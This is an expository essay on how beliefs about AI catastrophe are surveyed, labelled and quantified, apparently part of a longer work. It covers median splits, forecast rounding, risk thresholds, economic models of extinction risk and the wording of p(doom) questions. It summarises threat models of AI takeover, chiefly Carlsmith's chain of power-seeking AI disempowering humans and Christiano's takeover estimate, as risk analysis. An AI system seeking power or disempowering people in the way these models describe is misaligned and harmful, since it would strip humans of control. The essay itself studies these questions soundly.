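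Splitting people into two groups on a trait can make a real relationship seem to vanish in a small sample. MacCallum and colleagues simulated 50 people with two related traits and found a statistically significant correlation of 0.30. When they split one trait at its median, the correlation fell to 0.21 and was no longer significant. When they split both traits, it fell to 0.06.

Splitting can also create false findings. In another simulation, an outcome depended on only one of two correlated traits. Ordinary regression gave the other trait no weight, but splitting both traits at the median made it appear to have a significant effect of its own. This happens because people in the same half of the first trait still differ on it, and the second trait partly tracks those differences. Suppose support for a pause depends only on p(doom), and people who distrust AI companies tend to have a higher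 p(doom). A pollster who recorded only "optimist or pessimist" and "trusting or distrustful" could wrongly conclude that distrust increases support by itself.

According to *Breaking up is Hard to Do* (Streiner, 2002), however, splitting a scale in two is justified when its distribution is highly skewed or its relation to another variable is nonlinear. Both conditions could apply here. ESPAI's answers on extremely bad outcomes have a mean of 9% and a median of 5%, so a minority of high answers is raising the average. Because of this skew, the factor of 0.80, which assumes a bell curve, is only a rough guide for p(doom).

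Support for building advanced AI could depend nonlinearly on how dangerous people think it is. If everyone opposed building it when they put the risk above 5%, support would drop suddenly at that point, and a label that divided people there would predict their position perfectly. But thresholds probably vary between people, and the line between net optimists and net pessimists has no particular connection with them.

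### Rounding forecasts into words

The loss can be measured by the accuracy of predictions as well as by correlations. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed among themselves that it had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro. In writing, they told President Kennedy only that it had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) retell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* and then test whether vague language reduces accuracy in general.

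Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 numerical forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers divided the scale from 0% to 100% into equal categories and rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its category. With three categories, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83%.

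They then compared the Brier scores before and after rounding. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The table shows how much rounding increased the error on average.

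| Number of categories | Comparable wording | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | "We judge that..." | 31% | 562% |
| 3 | Low, moderate or high confidence | 12% | 236% |
| 7 | Seven terms from "remote" to "almost certain" | 2% | 40% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so high partly because their errors were already tiny. If someone gives a 2% chance to an event that does not happen, the score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to the nearer of two categories changes it to 25% and raises the score to 0.0625, about 156 times as large.

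Calling someone an optimist or a pessimist resembles the two-category case, where the loss was greatest. Most forecasters lost little with seven categories, but those categories would work less well for beliefs about AI catastrophe. The lowest, "remote", covers everything up to 14%. In ESPAI, 62% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability below 10%, so their answers would all be labeled "remote", whether they were 9% or 0.1%. Categories for such beliefs would need to be much narrower near zero.

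The distinctions people draw near zero are less clearly worth keeping. Rounding forecasts in the lowest category raised the average error by 3.4%, but slightly improved accuracy on the median question. Under a scoring rule that gives more weight to confident mistakes, rounding these forecasts also helped on average. But for superforecasters, rounding raised the average error in this category by 86%. Distinguishing 1% from 5% was therefore informative when very good forecasters did it, but often not when others did.

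Friedman and colleagues also had to use questions that would soon have answers. The volunteers made their forecasts on average 76 days before a question closed, so the results may not carry over to events decades away. But when describing a stance, what the person believes matters as well as accuracy. If Ruth believes the chance of an extremely bad outcome is 2%, recording it as 7% misreports her belief even if the true chance is 7%.

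### Testing whether types are real

All these losses depend on views varying smoothly from person to person. If AI researchers fell into two groups, one always giving probabilities near 1% and the other always near 50%, a label for each group would preserve almost everything worth knowing. The small differences within each group might be noise, and discarding them could make the description more accurate.

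The simplest check for distinct groups, though a rough one, is to draw a histogram of people's answers and look for two peaks (bimodality). Two equally large groups that each follow a bell curve with the same spread produce two peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart, so a histogram with one peak can still contain two real groups. Peaks can also appear where there are no groups, because people tend to answer with round numbers such as 10% and 50%.

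Another approach is to fit a mixture model, which treats the population as a blend of several groups, as latent class analysis does. Its weakness as a test for groups is that it assumes they exist. If people vary smoothly along a skewed scale, a model with three or four groups may still fit better than a model with one, because several humps added together can approximate a skewed curve. A fairer test is to fit a model with a continuous scale to the same answers and compare how well the two models fit.

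Psychologists developed taxometric methods to test whether people fall into distinct types or vary along a scale. One of these methods, MAXCOV, needs at least three questions that are supposed to distinguish the types. The researcher sorts people by their answers to one question, divides them into slices in that order, and measures how strongly the answers to two other questions vary together within each slice.

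The invented worried and calm types from the discussion of latent class analysis show why this works. The chance of agreeing about jobs was 90% for worried people and 20% for calm ones, and the chance of distrusting AI was 80% and 30%. Within each type, the two answers were unrelated. They go together only when a slice contains both types, since a person who gives one worried answer is then more likely to be a worried person. If w is the share of worried people in a slice, the covariance of the two answers (a measure of how much they vary together) is

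w × (1 − w) × (0.9 − 0.2) × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.35 × w × (1 − w)

This is about 0.017 in a slice where 5% or 95% of people are worried, and 0.088 where half are, so a graph of the slices peaks in the middle. If there are no types and everyone falls on a single scale of worry, the graph is usually much flatter.

Real graphs are messier, so researchers now simulate two data sets that resemble their own, one with types and one with a continuous scale, and calculate which one's graph is closer to theirs. The result is an index from 0 to 1. Values above 0.55 count as evidence for types, values below 0.45 count as evidence for a scale, and values in between are ambiguous.

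Most claims to have found types of people fail this test. In *Dimensions over categories*, Haslam, McGrath and colleagues collected 317 results that used the index, mostly on mental disorders and personality. About 76% favoured a scale, 17% favoured types and the rest were ambiguous. The best candidates for real types included autism and problem gambling. The traits with strong evidence for a scale included attitudes such as religious fundamentalism and racism, which are probably the closest comparison for views on AI. Among studies that did not use the index, including older ones, 58% of results favoured types, which suggests that many of those types were artefacts of weaker methods.

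Haslam and colleagues also checked for samples that combine people from different sources, because mixing sources can produce types that do not exist in the population. Studies that recruit AI experts from several sources, as Field's did, are prone to this problem. If someone surveyed only committed safety researchers and committed sceptics, they would find two separate types because they had left out everyone in between.

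The AI surveys described so far give weaker evidence for types than a taxometric result would. Rafe and colleagues' four types were stable, but sections of a continuous scale could be too, and Field's two clusters group opinions rather than people. ESPAI's respondents ranged from extremely optimistic to extremely pessimistic, and the 64% who gave some probability to both extremes do not fit into two camps that each foresee only one future.

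ESPAI's public data would not be ideal for testing whether respondents fall into types. The five probabilities must add up to 100%, so raising one means lowering another, and the answers would be related even if there were no types. Most of the other questions went only to some respondents, so fewer people answered the same set. A better test would ask everyone in a broad sample of researchers several separate questions about the danger.

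## Separating how likely harm is from how much risk to accept

Even if we knew all of someone's probabilities, we could not tell whether they want anyone to build advanced AI. That also depends on how much risk they are willing to accept. A simple rule from decision theory separates this risk tolerance from their optimism.

### A rule for going ahead

Consider again a person deciding whether a company should build superintelligence, with only two possible results. If it goes well, the world is better by an amount G than if nobody had built it. If it goes badly, the world is worse by an amount L. If p is the probability that it goes badly, building has a positive expected value when

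(1 − p) × G > p × L

Solving for p gives the person's risk threshold:

p* = G / (G + L)

The person should go ahead if p is below p* and refuse if p is above p*. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss to the gain. The table shows three invented people who all set G at 1.

| | p(doom) | L | Threshold | Expected value of building | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 10% | 4 | 20% | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | Goes ahead |
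| Tom | 10% | 99 | 1% | 0.9 − 9.9 = −9 | Refuses |
| Lena | 2% | 99 | 1% | 0.98 − 1.98 = −1 | Refuses |

All three are net optimists. Lena is the most optimistic, but she refuses and Maya goes ahead. Grouping them by decision would put Tom and Lena together, although Tom thinks catastrophe is five times as likely as Lena does.

When L is much larger than G, doubling L roughly halves the threshold. People's estimates of L can easily differ by a factor of ten or more, since some count only people alive today and others also count every later generation. These differences can outweigh large differences in probability, so Tom could lower his p(doom) from 10% to 2% and still refuse.

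With more than two outcomes, G is the average gain across the good ones and L is the average loss across the bad ones. Someone who expects a bad outcome to mean comfortable disempowerment may therefore have a much higher threshold than someone who expects extinction.

### What "concern" and "optimism" combine

Many surveys ask how concerned people are, which mixes p with L. The 2023 round of ESPAI asked researchers how much concern each of eleven AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. For the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 73% did for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario may worry people because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that readers can't tell which from the ratings.

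A respondent might think deepfakes are almost certain to do moderate harm, and that an engineered virus is unlikely but could kill millions. Suppose the first is an 80% chance of losing 10 units of value and the second is a 0.8% chance of losing 1,000. Both have an expected loss of 8, so the respondent could reasonably give them the same rating. The types found by Rafe and colleagues and by Stone rest largely on questions about concern, so they are ambiguous in the same way. Someone in the Extreme Alarm group may think harm is very likely, or that it is less likely but would be much worse.

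"Optimism" combines even more ideas. In a forum argument about the label "AI optimist", one commenter wrote that the word merges probability, utility and "steam", by which they meant having a plan and trusting oneself to carry it out. It can therefore be unclear which of two people is the optimist. One might put the probability of extinction below 1%, consider it terrible and have no idea how to make it less likely. The other, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, might think extinction likely and terrible, and still work hard to prevent it.

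Another commenter distinguished believing that doom is unlikely from having a cheerful temperament. People generally admire cheerfulness, so calling a low p(doom) "optimistic" can make an estimate seem like a virtue. Neither temperament nor steam appears in the threshold formula. Both may affect how hard a person works to reduce the risk, but we can't infer from them how much risk the person would accept.

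### Risk attitude

The formula also assumes that people care only about expected value. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) shows how this can fail, using the example of two diners. Nate and Kate both value a meal at restaurant A more than twice as much as one at restaurant B. Both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at A and are certain to get one at B. Nate tries A, while Kate goes to B because she prefers the guaranteed table. They agree about the probabilities and the meals but have different attitudes to risk.

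The standard theory explains caution by the shape of a person's utility function. If each extra dollar is worth less to someone than the one before, the function is curved, and a sure $50 is worth more to them than a coin toss for $100. People whose utility functions curve more are more cautious.

Some common choices do not fit any utility function, however curved. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Let nothing be worth 0, $1 million be worth 1 and $5 million be worth x. The preference for the certain million implies

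1 > 0.89 + 0.1x, so 0.1x < 0.11

while the preference for the chance of $5 million implies 0.1x > 0.11. No value of x satisfies both. The economist Maurice Allais described this pattern in 1953. Defenders of the standard theory reply that people who choose this way are being irrational.

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks such caution can be rational, and gives the worst outcomes extra weight directly. Her method starts with the worst outcome and adds the improvement from getting something better, multiplied by a function of its probability. For a cautious person this function might be the square. Take a coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100, and assume for simplicity that utility is the same as money. The ordinary expected value is

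−100 + 0.5 × 300 = 50

but with the probability squared it is

−100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25

and the cautious person refuses the bet.

The same method applies to Maya, whose worst outcome is worth −4 and who has a 90% chance of an outcome worth 5 more. If she squares the probability, building is worth −4 + 0.81 × 5 = 0.05, so she only just goes ahead. If she cubes it, the value is −4 + 0.729 × 5 = −0.36, and she refuses. Her threshold falls from 20% to about 11% with the square and 7% with the cube, though her p(doom) and her view of the outcomes are unchanged.

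Someone who refuses at 10% may therefore do so because they think extinction is extremely bad, as Tom does, or because they weight the worst case heavily. For this reason, Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to record risk attitude separately from utility. They add a third diner, Tate, who avoids restaurant A because he dislikes the food. Kate and Tate choose the same restaurant, but Kate has more in common with Nate. "Risk-tolerant" is similarly ambiguous, since it could describe someone who doesn't mind gambling or someone who thinks there is little to lose.

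### Growth against the risk of extinction

Economists have tried to calculate how much risk a society should accept. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone as soon as people switch it on. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare has to decide whether to use it.

The answer depends heavily on γ, the curvature of utility. If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If γ is 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the next 0.25 and the next 0.125, so the total gain can never reach 1. Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, a typical figure for the United States and roughly six times average annual consumption per person.

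The table gives the highest risk of extinction that the planner would accept.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The 7.1% comes from the threshold formula. With γ at 2, a year of life at today's consumption has a utility of 6, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. Without AI, ordinary 2% growth would bring the average utility to 6.5, after discounting later years as Jones does. Infinite consumption would therefore add only 0.5, and extinction would remove 6.5, so the threshold is 0.5 / (0.5 + 6.5), or 7.1%.

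Halving the death rate raises the threshold so much because longer life does not lose its value as people get richer. Whether AI would halve the death rate is a question of fact, so a person's risk threshold depends on what they believe AI could achieve as well as on their values. Two people with identical values could have thresholds of 4.9% and 29% because only one of them expects AI to cure most diseases.

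Jones also considers an AI that people can run for as long as they like, with a 1% chance of extinction each year. Since a year of life is worth six years' consumption, this risk is as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% that growth adds. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable and the equivalent loss rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10%. With logarithmic utility they stop after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk has reached 33%. With γ at 2 they stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%. Small differences in probability can matter a great deal near a threshold. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the equivalent loss is 12% from the start, and people should never run the AI, even with logarithmic utility.

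Jones calls the yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up" and uses the model to show what the answer depends on. In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse than that, so they would accept less risk.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get far more cautious results from a similar model. In their model, AI takes over the economy and raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With logarithmic utility and a 3% discount rate, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of up to 45%. The limit falls to 0.28% with a utility curvature of 1.5, which they consider realistic, and to about 0.001% with a curvature of 2.

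Jones's limit for a curvature of 2 is 4.9%, thousands of times higher. Most of the gap comes from the value of being alive in each model. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a bare minimum at which life is worth nothing, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times this minimum. With a curvature of 1.5, people already have more than 99% of the maximum possible utility, and a year of life is worth about 430 years' consumption. Jones uses six years' consumption, based on studies of the value of a statistical life. The 0.28% figure is therefore probably much too low for an ordinarily cautious person who cares about extinction only because people would die.

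Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much the planner would pay to make AI safe. With logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. In an economy growing at 30% a year, consumption would return to its original level in about seven years, so the sacrifice is smaller than it sounds. To remove a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a further 1% risk fifty years later, the planner would still give up about 25%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

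The same planner would accept a 45% risk if the only alternative were to do without the AI. Someone can be very risk-tolerant in this sense and still want to spend enormous sums on safety. A poll that asked only whether to build the AI would not measure that willingness to spend.

### Counting only people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that even a very high p(doom) can be compatible with building superintelligence. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He argues that everyone alive today will die without superintelligence, and that it might cure ageing.

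Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence would cut everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. In terms of the threshold formula, L is 40 years and G is 1,360, so

p* = 1,360 / 1,400 = 97.1%

On Bostrom's main assumptions, someone with a p(doom) of 90% should support building superintelligence, although that person would count as a doomer under almost any typology. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable p(doom) would be 20/60, or 33.3%.

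The result depends on how much people care about the distant future. If they discount later years by 3% a year, 40 years of life are worth about 18 undiscounted years and 1,400 are worth about 33, so the threshold falls to 44%. If the risk is 50% and safety research makes no progress, the best time to launch in one of Bostrom's tables is "as soon as possible" without discounting and "never" with 3% discounting.

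Waiting may also make superintelligence safer, so delay is an option besides building it now or never. If safety research reduces the risk by a tenth each year, the best delay without discounting is about eight months when the risk starts at 20% and over nine years when it starts at 50%. A person's p(doom) therefore depends on when they imagine the launch, and someone who opposes building superintelligence now may support building it later without changing their views.

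*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people who are already alive. One critic on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper said that this assumption settles the answer in advance. The critic added that living people also care about humanity's future, and that almost any politician would consider universal infertility a catastrophe even if everyone lived happily until they died. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on future generations than on the present one, and that philosophers often work out what follows from a view without endorsing it. Bostrom's earlier papers mostly took the perspective of all possible future people, which makes reducing extinction risk a central concern.

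The critic is right that the 97% depends on this assumption. Suppose someone accepts all of Bostrom's figures but also values the survival of later generations as much as 10,000 extra years of life for each person now alive. Then L is 10,040 years, and the threshold falls to 1,360 / 11,400, or about 12%. Their beliefs about the danger and about what superintelligence could do have not changed.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, also found that the acceptable level of risk depends on whose interests count. He found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular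 policy, but does suggest moving quickly towards AGI and being ready to pause briefly before full deployment.

### What people's choices reveal

What AI developers do is an unreliable guide to what they believe. People sometimes argue, for example, that nobody would build something they thought might kill everyone. But under the threshold formula, Maya's decision to go ahead shows only that her p(doom) is below her threshold. Her p(doom) could be 10% with a threshold of 20%, or 60% with a threshold of 70%.

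Observing more of a person's choices can help separate their probabilities from their values, if the choices include suitable bets. In an essay written in 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed starting with an event that the person does not care about in itself, such as how a coin lands. If they prefer one prize to another but don't care which prize goes with heads and which with tails, they must think heads and tails equally likely. An observer can then use bets on the coin to measure how much the person values different prizes, and use those values to work out the person's probabilities from their bets on other events. For example, suppose the best prize is worth 100 to the person, the worst 0 and a third 30. If they find the third prize exactly as good as a bet that gives the best prize if it rains and the worst if it doesn't, their probability of rain is 30%.

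In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved more generally that if a person's preferences among all possible bets follow certain rules, a single set of probabilities fits them, along with utilities that are fixed except for their zero point and unit. The result relies on the assumption that a prize is worth the same to the person whatever else happens. An umbrella breaks this assumption because it is worth more when it rains. Economists call such values state-dependent.

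State-dependent values make it impossible to recover a unique set of probabilities from choices alone. Maya gives 10% to catastrophe and counts it as a loss of 4. Imagine someone who gives it only 2%, but cares five times as much about everything that happens in that case, so that catastrophe is a loss of 20. This person also cares slightly less about what happens if AI goes well, and counts the gain as 0.918 instead of 1. For Maya, building is worth

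0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5

and for the other person it is worth

0.98 × 0.918 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.5

A precaution that halved the damage in the bad case would be worth an extra 0.2 to each of them. They would make the same choice between any two options whose results depended only on whether AI went well. An observer therefore could not tell from those choices which of them had a p(doom) of 10%.

Even a person who thought extinction 90% likely would pay nothing for a ticket that paid $1,000 if it happened, because they wouldn't be alive to collect. The price they would pay for the ticket therefore doesn't show how likely they think extinction is. Everyday behaviour is no easier to interpret. Someone who stops saving for retirement may expect AI to kill everyone, may expect it to make everyone rich, or may just be impatient. The simplest way to separate a person's probabilities from their values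 is to ask for both, though the answers may be unreliable for other reasons.

As the earlier example of a careless rival showed, choices also depend on what a person thinks would happen if they refused. Growiec and Prettner note that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given p(doom) estimates of roughly 10% to 25% and continue to build. They suggest that such leaders may be unusually willing to gamble, or may feel forced to by competition. If a leader is certain that a rival will build the same AI with a risk q, the advantage of building it first with a risk p is

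(q − p) × (G + L)

This is positive whenever q is greater than p, however large L is. The leader's values then make no difference to the decision, so no one can infer them from it.

Even Tom would build if the rival's risk were 12%, because letting the rival go ahead would be worth 0.88 − 11.88 = −11 to him, compared with −9 for building. He would refuse only if he thought refusing had more than about an 18% chance of stopping the project everywhere. Two people with Tom's values and p(doom) could therefore make opposite choices, as Coxon and Hubinger did, if one put that chance at 10% and the other at 30%.

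People's views on a pause also depend on what they think it would lead to. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or computing power might build up during the pause and make later progress more sudden. Someone who finds these outcomes likely could oppose a pause despite having a high p(doom) and a low risk threshold.

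## Stating what a probability of doom refers to

We can compare a person's p(doom) with their risk threshold only if both refer to the same catastrophe, but people who give a figure in public seldom say which one they mean. For the number to describe a belief, the speaker has to specify the event, the deadline, the cause, and how they assume people will respond to the danger.

Amodei has put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. That could mean extinction, or a war or pandemic from which humanity eventually recovers. He gave no deadline in that statement, and he didn't say whether he expected governments and companies to carry on as they are or to take precautions.

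The longer quotation from Amodei in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) shows that his figure of 10% to 25% combines different causes, including both the risk of a model going wrong and the risk from people, organisations and states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes only the first half, in a passage about misaligned AI, so a reader could easily take the whole figure as the risk of losing control. The same passage quotes Bengio's "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", which specifies none of the four things.

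### Event, deadline, cause and response

According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" usually covers extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation, but the exact scenarios vary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats these as separate outcomes that can overlap. A speaker's p(doom) can depend heavily on which of them they count. One forum writer had met people who thought AI might kill 99.999% of humans but would keep a few thousand alive, so they gave a p(doom) of about 0%.

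In 2023, Christiano published three probabilities that could each be reported as his p(doom). He gave a 22% chance to an AI takeover, a 20% chance to most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% chance to humanity irreversibly messing up its future in that period.

King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists several meanings of the term, including death within five to ten years and death shortly after someone builds AGI. A reader replied with an imaginary conversation. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, by which she means disempowerment. Bob says his is 5%, by which he means extinction, and that building AI is worth the risk. He thinks disempowerment is 95% likely but accepts it for the sake of progress. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob expects humans to stay in charge. They agree that disempowerment is likely and disagree about how bad it would be, but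 their numbers make it look as if they disagree about how likely it is.

Deadlines can change a figure just as much. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction in the next ten years, and the same chance in every later decade if humanity is still there. Over a century the risk is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

so this person could truthfully report either 10% or 65%. Some people do have the next five or ten years in mind when they state a p(doom), and others mean this century. Hubinger's "more than 10%" at least came with both an event and a deadline.

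A probability can cover every way that AI might bring about the event, or only some of them. In 2021 Rob Bensinger asked roughly 117 people working on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. In one question the loss resulted from too little technical safety research, and in the other from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Kauk (2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*) put one of ESPAI's questions to 241 language models and also had each name the most likely primary cause: loss of control, competitive pressure, organisational failure or malicious use. These causes overlap, since a company might lose control of a model because it was racing a competitor. Adding separate estimates of the four risks would therefore count some catastrophes twice.

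Surveys rarely state an assumption about how people will respond to AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is a partial exception. In the survey it reports, the audience at a Harvard event answered an ESPAI question with an "unimpeded" condition added in parentheses. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers ESPAI surveyed. The added condition may explain part of the gap, but so may the kind of people who attend such events, the answer format and two more years of AI progress.

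A question could specify the outcome, cause, deadline and conditions like this: "If governments pass no new restrictions on AI, what is the probability that AI systems acting against their developers' wishes will kill at least 99% of people before 2100?" The wording is clumsy, but two people who answered it would be estimating nearly the same thing.

### ESPAI's three extinction questions

ESPAI originally asked only about "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as an example. Grace (2022) explains in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that it seemed unclear in retrospect how bad an outcome had to be, so she added questions that mentioned extinction explicitly. By 2023 there were three such questions, and each respondent received one at random. All three asked for the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment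 of the human species", but they differed in the cause and the deadline.

| Question | Cause, as worded | Deadline, as worded | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI cause | "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year limit | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

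The shares come from Grace and colleagues, who describe them in one place as the shares giving "greater than 10%" and in the abstract as the shares giving 10% or more. The abstract must be correct, because the median answer to the loss-of-control question was 10%, which would be impossible if 51% of people had given a higher answer.

Extinction through loss of control is one kind of AI-caused extinction, so it cannot be more probable than AI-caused extinction overall. Yet the loss-of-control question got higher answers than the general question in both 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) suggests that the 2022 result could be due to noise, since different people answered each question, or to the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging a story's probability by how well it fits one's picture of the world. This habit can make a specific story seem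 more likely than a general one that includes it. In the best-known example from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people thought that Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

Noise could explain the difference in medians. Many respondents choose either 5% or 10%, so a small change in the share who reach 10% can double the median, and here that share differed by only four percentage points. Noise is a much weaker explanation for the difference in means, because given the number of respondents in 2023 and how widely their answers varied, chance alone would produce a gap of 3.2 points in this direction less than 1% of the time. The wording therefore probably had some effect. The representativeness heuristic is one possible reason. Another is that some respondents may have misread the question as asking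 how likely extinction would be if humans could not control advanced AI, a conditional probability that could be much higher.

We can't use these answers to work out how much of the risk the researchers attribute to other causes, such as misuse, because subtracting one median from the other would give −5%. The survey would have to ask the same people about both events, so that they could notice any inconsistency.

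As expected, the mean answer was slightly lower with the 100-year limit (14.4%) than without it (16.2%). Taken at face value, these means imply that researchers place about 89% of the risk within the next century. AI Impacts points out that someone who gives 5% to the next 100 years must give at least 5% to all time, so the median answer to the 100-year question supports the median answer without a deadline.

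The mean answer to the older question about "extremely bad" outcomes is only 9%, although respondents were told to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which should if anything raise the probability of extinction. Perhaps some respondents did not count disempowerment as extremely bad, or gave the worst outcome a lower probability because they had to divide 100% among five outcomes.

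All the wordings combine extinction with disempowerment and leave respondents to decide what counts as "similarly" severe. They also don't specify how people will respond, so one researcher may have assumed strict regulation and another none.

### Conditional estimates

A conditional probability makes such an assumption explicit. *In partial defence of p(doom)* (2025) gives a p(doom) of around 80% and explains that the other 20% comes mostly from the chance that the US government will stop everyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. Suppose that this chance is 15% and that nobody dies if the government succeeds. The probability of doom if the government does not step in is then

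0.80 / (1 − 0.15) = 94%

The writer thinks superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal, but someone who saw only the 80% might think the writer gave it one chance in five of turning out well by itself.

For the study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts made two sets of estimates in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, they judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Assuming "pragmatic mitigations", they put only five risks above 10%, including dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power. Comparing the two sets shows how much the experts thought precautions would achieve. However, the study's threshold for a catastrophe was far below doom. A financial loss of more than $100 billion counted, and some hurricanes have cost more than that.

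The choice of condition also matters. A forum user suggested asking separately for the overall risk and for the risk if someone builds superintelligence soon with present techniques. A critic replied that nobody will build it with present techniques, so the conditional estimate could greatly overstate the danger, and listeners would still mistake it for a forecast.

### Breaking a risk into steps

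People can also estimate a risk by breaking it into steps and multiplying conditional probabilities. For three steps the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The best-known example is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first released in 2021. Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power in unintended ways would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

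| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI that plans and understands its situation | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
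| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

A reader who accepts every estimate except the third, and would put that one at 80%, gets about 10% and can see from the table exactly where they disagree with Carlsmith. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), experts and superforecasters estimated risks and tried to persuade one another. One participant found it frustrating to argue about a well-defined p(doom), but similarly learned that the main disagreement was over whether AI would be transformative this century.

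A product like this covers only one route to catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that blocking one route does not show that the overall risk is low, because others may remain open. Misuse can begin with a system that works exactly as its makers intended, and people could lose control gradually by delegating more and more decisions, without any sudden disaster. Suppose that Carlsmith's route has a 5% chance, misuse 4% and gradual loss of control 3%, and that the three are independent. The chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is

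1 − 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.97 = 11.5%

which is more than twice the figure for the first route alone.

Long chains can also make almost anything look improbable. Ten steps with an 80% chance each multiply to only 11%. People may underestimate the later steps because they don't fully imagine a world in which the earlier ones have already happened. Yudkowsky and others call this the multiple-stage fallacy. The fallacy can also make doom look too likely. If someone lists ten things that must all go right for humanity to survive and gives each an 80% chance, survival comes out at 11% and doom at 89%. One check is to also estimate the total directly and look into any large difference. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

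### Objections to p(doom)

Yudkowsky, whose own p(doom) is often listed as above 95%, wishes people would stop exchanging the number. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he objects that it is not conditional on any particular action and that people with the same number may have "wildly different models" of what will happen. He also doubts that most people have the training to state such a number meaningfully. He would rather ask people what "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" would prevent extinction.

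One reader replied that if AGI needs far more computing power than today's models, the least that could work is a permanent global halt enforced by China and the United States, and that if a training run costing less than $50 million would be enough, perhaps no policy could work. We can learn from this reply that the reader thinks the danger depends on how much computing power AGI needs, which we couldn't learn from a p(doom) of 90%.

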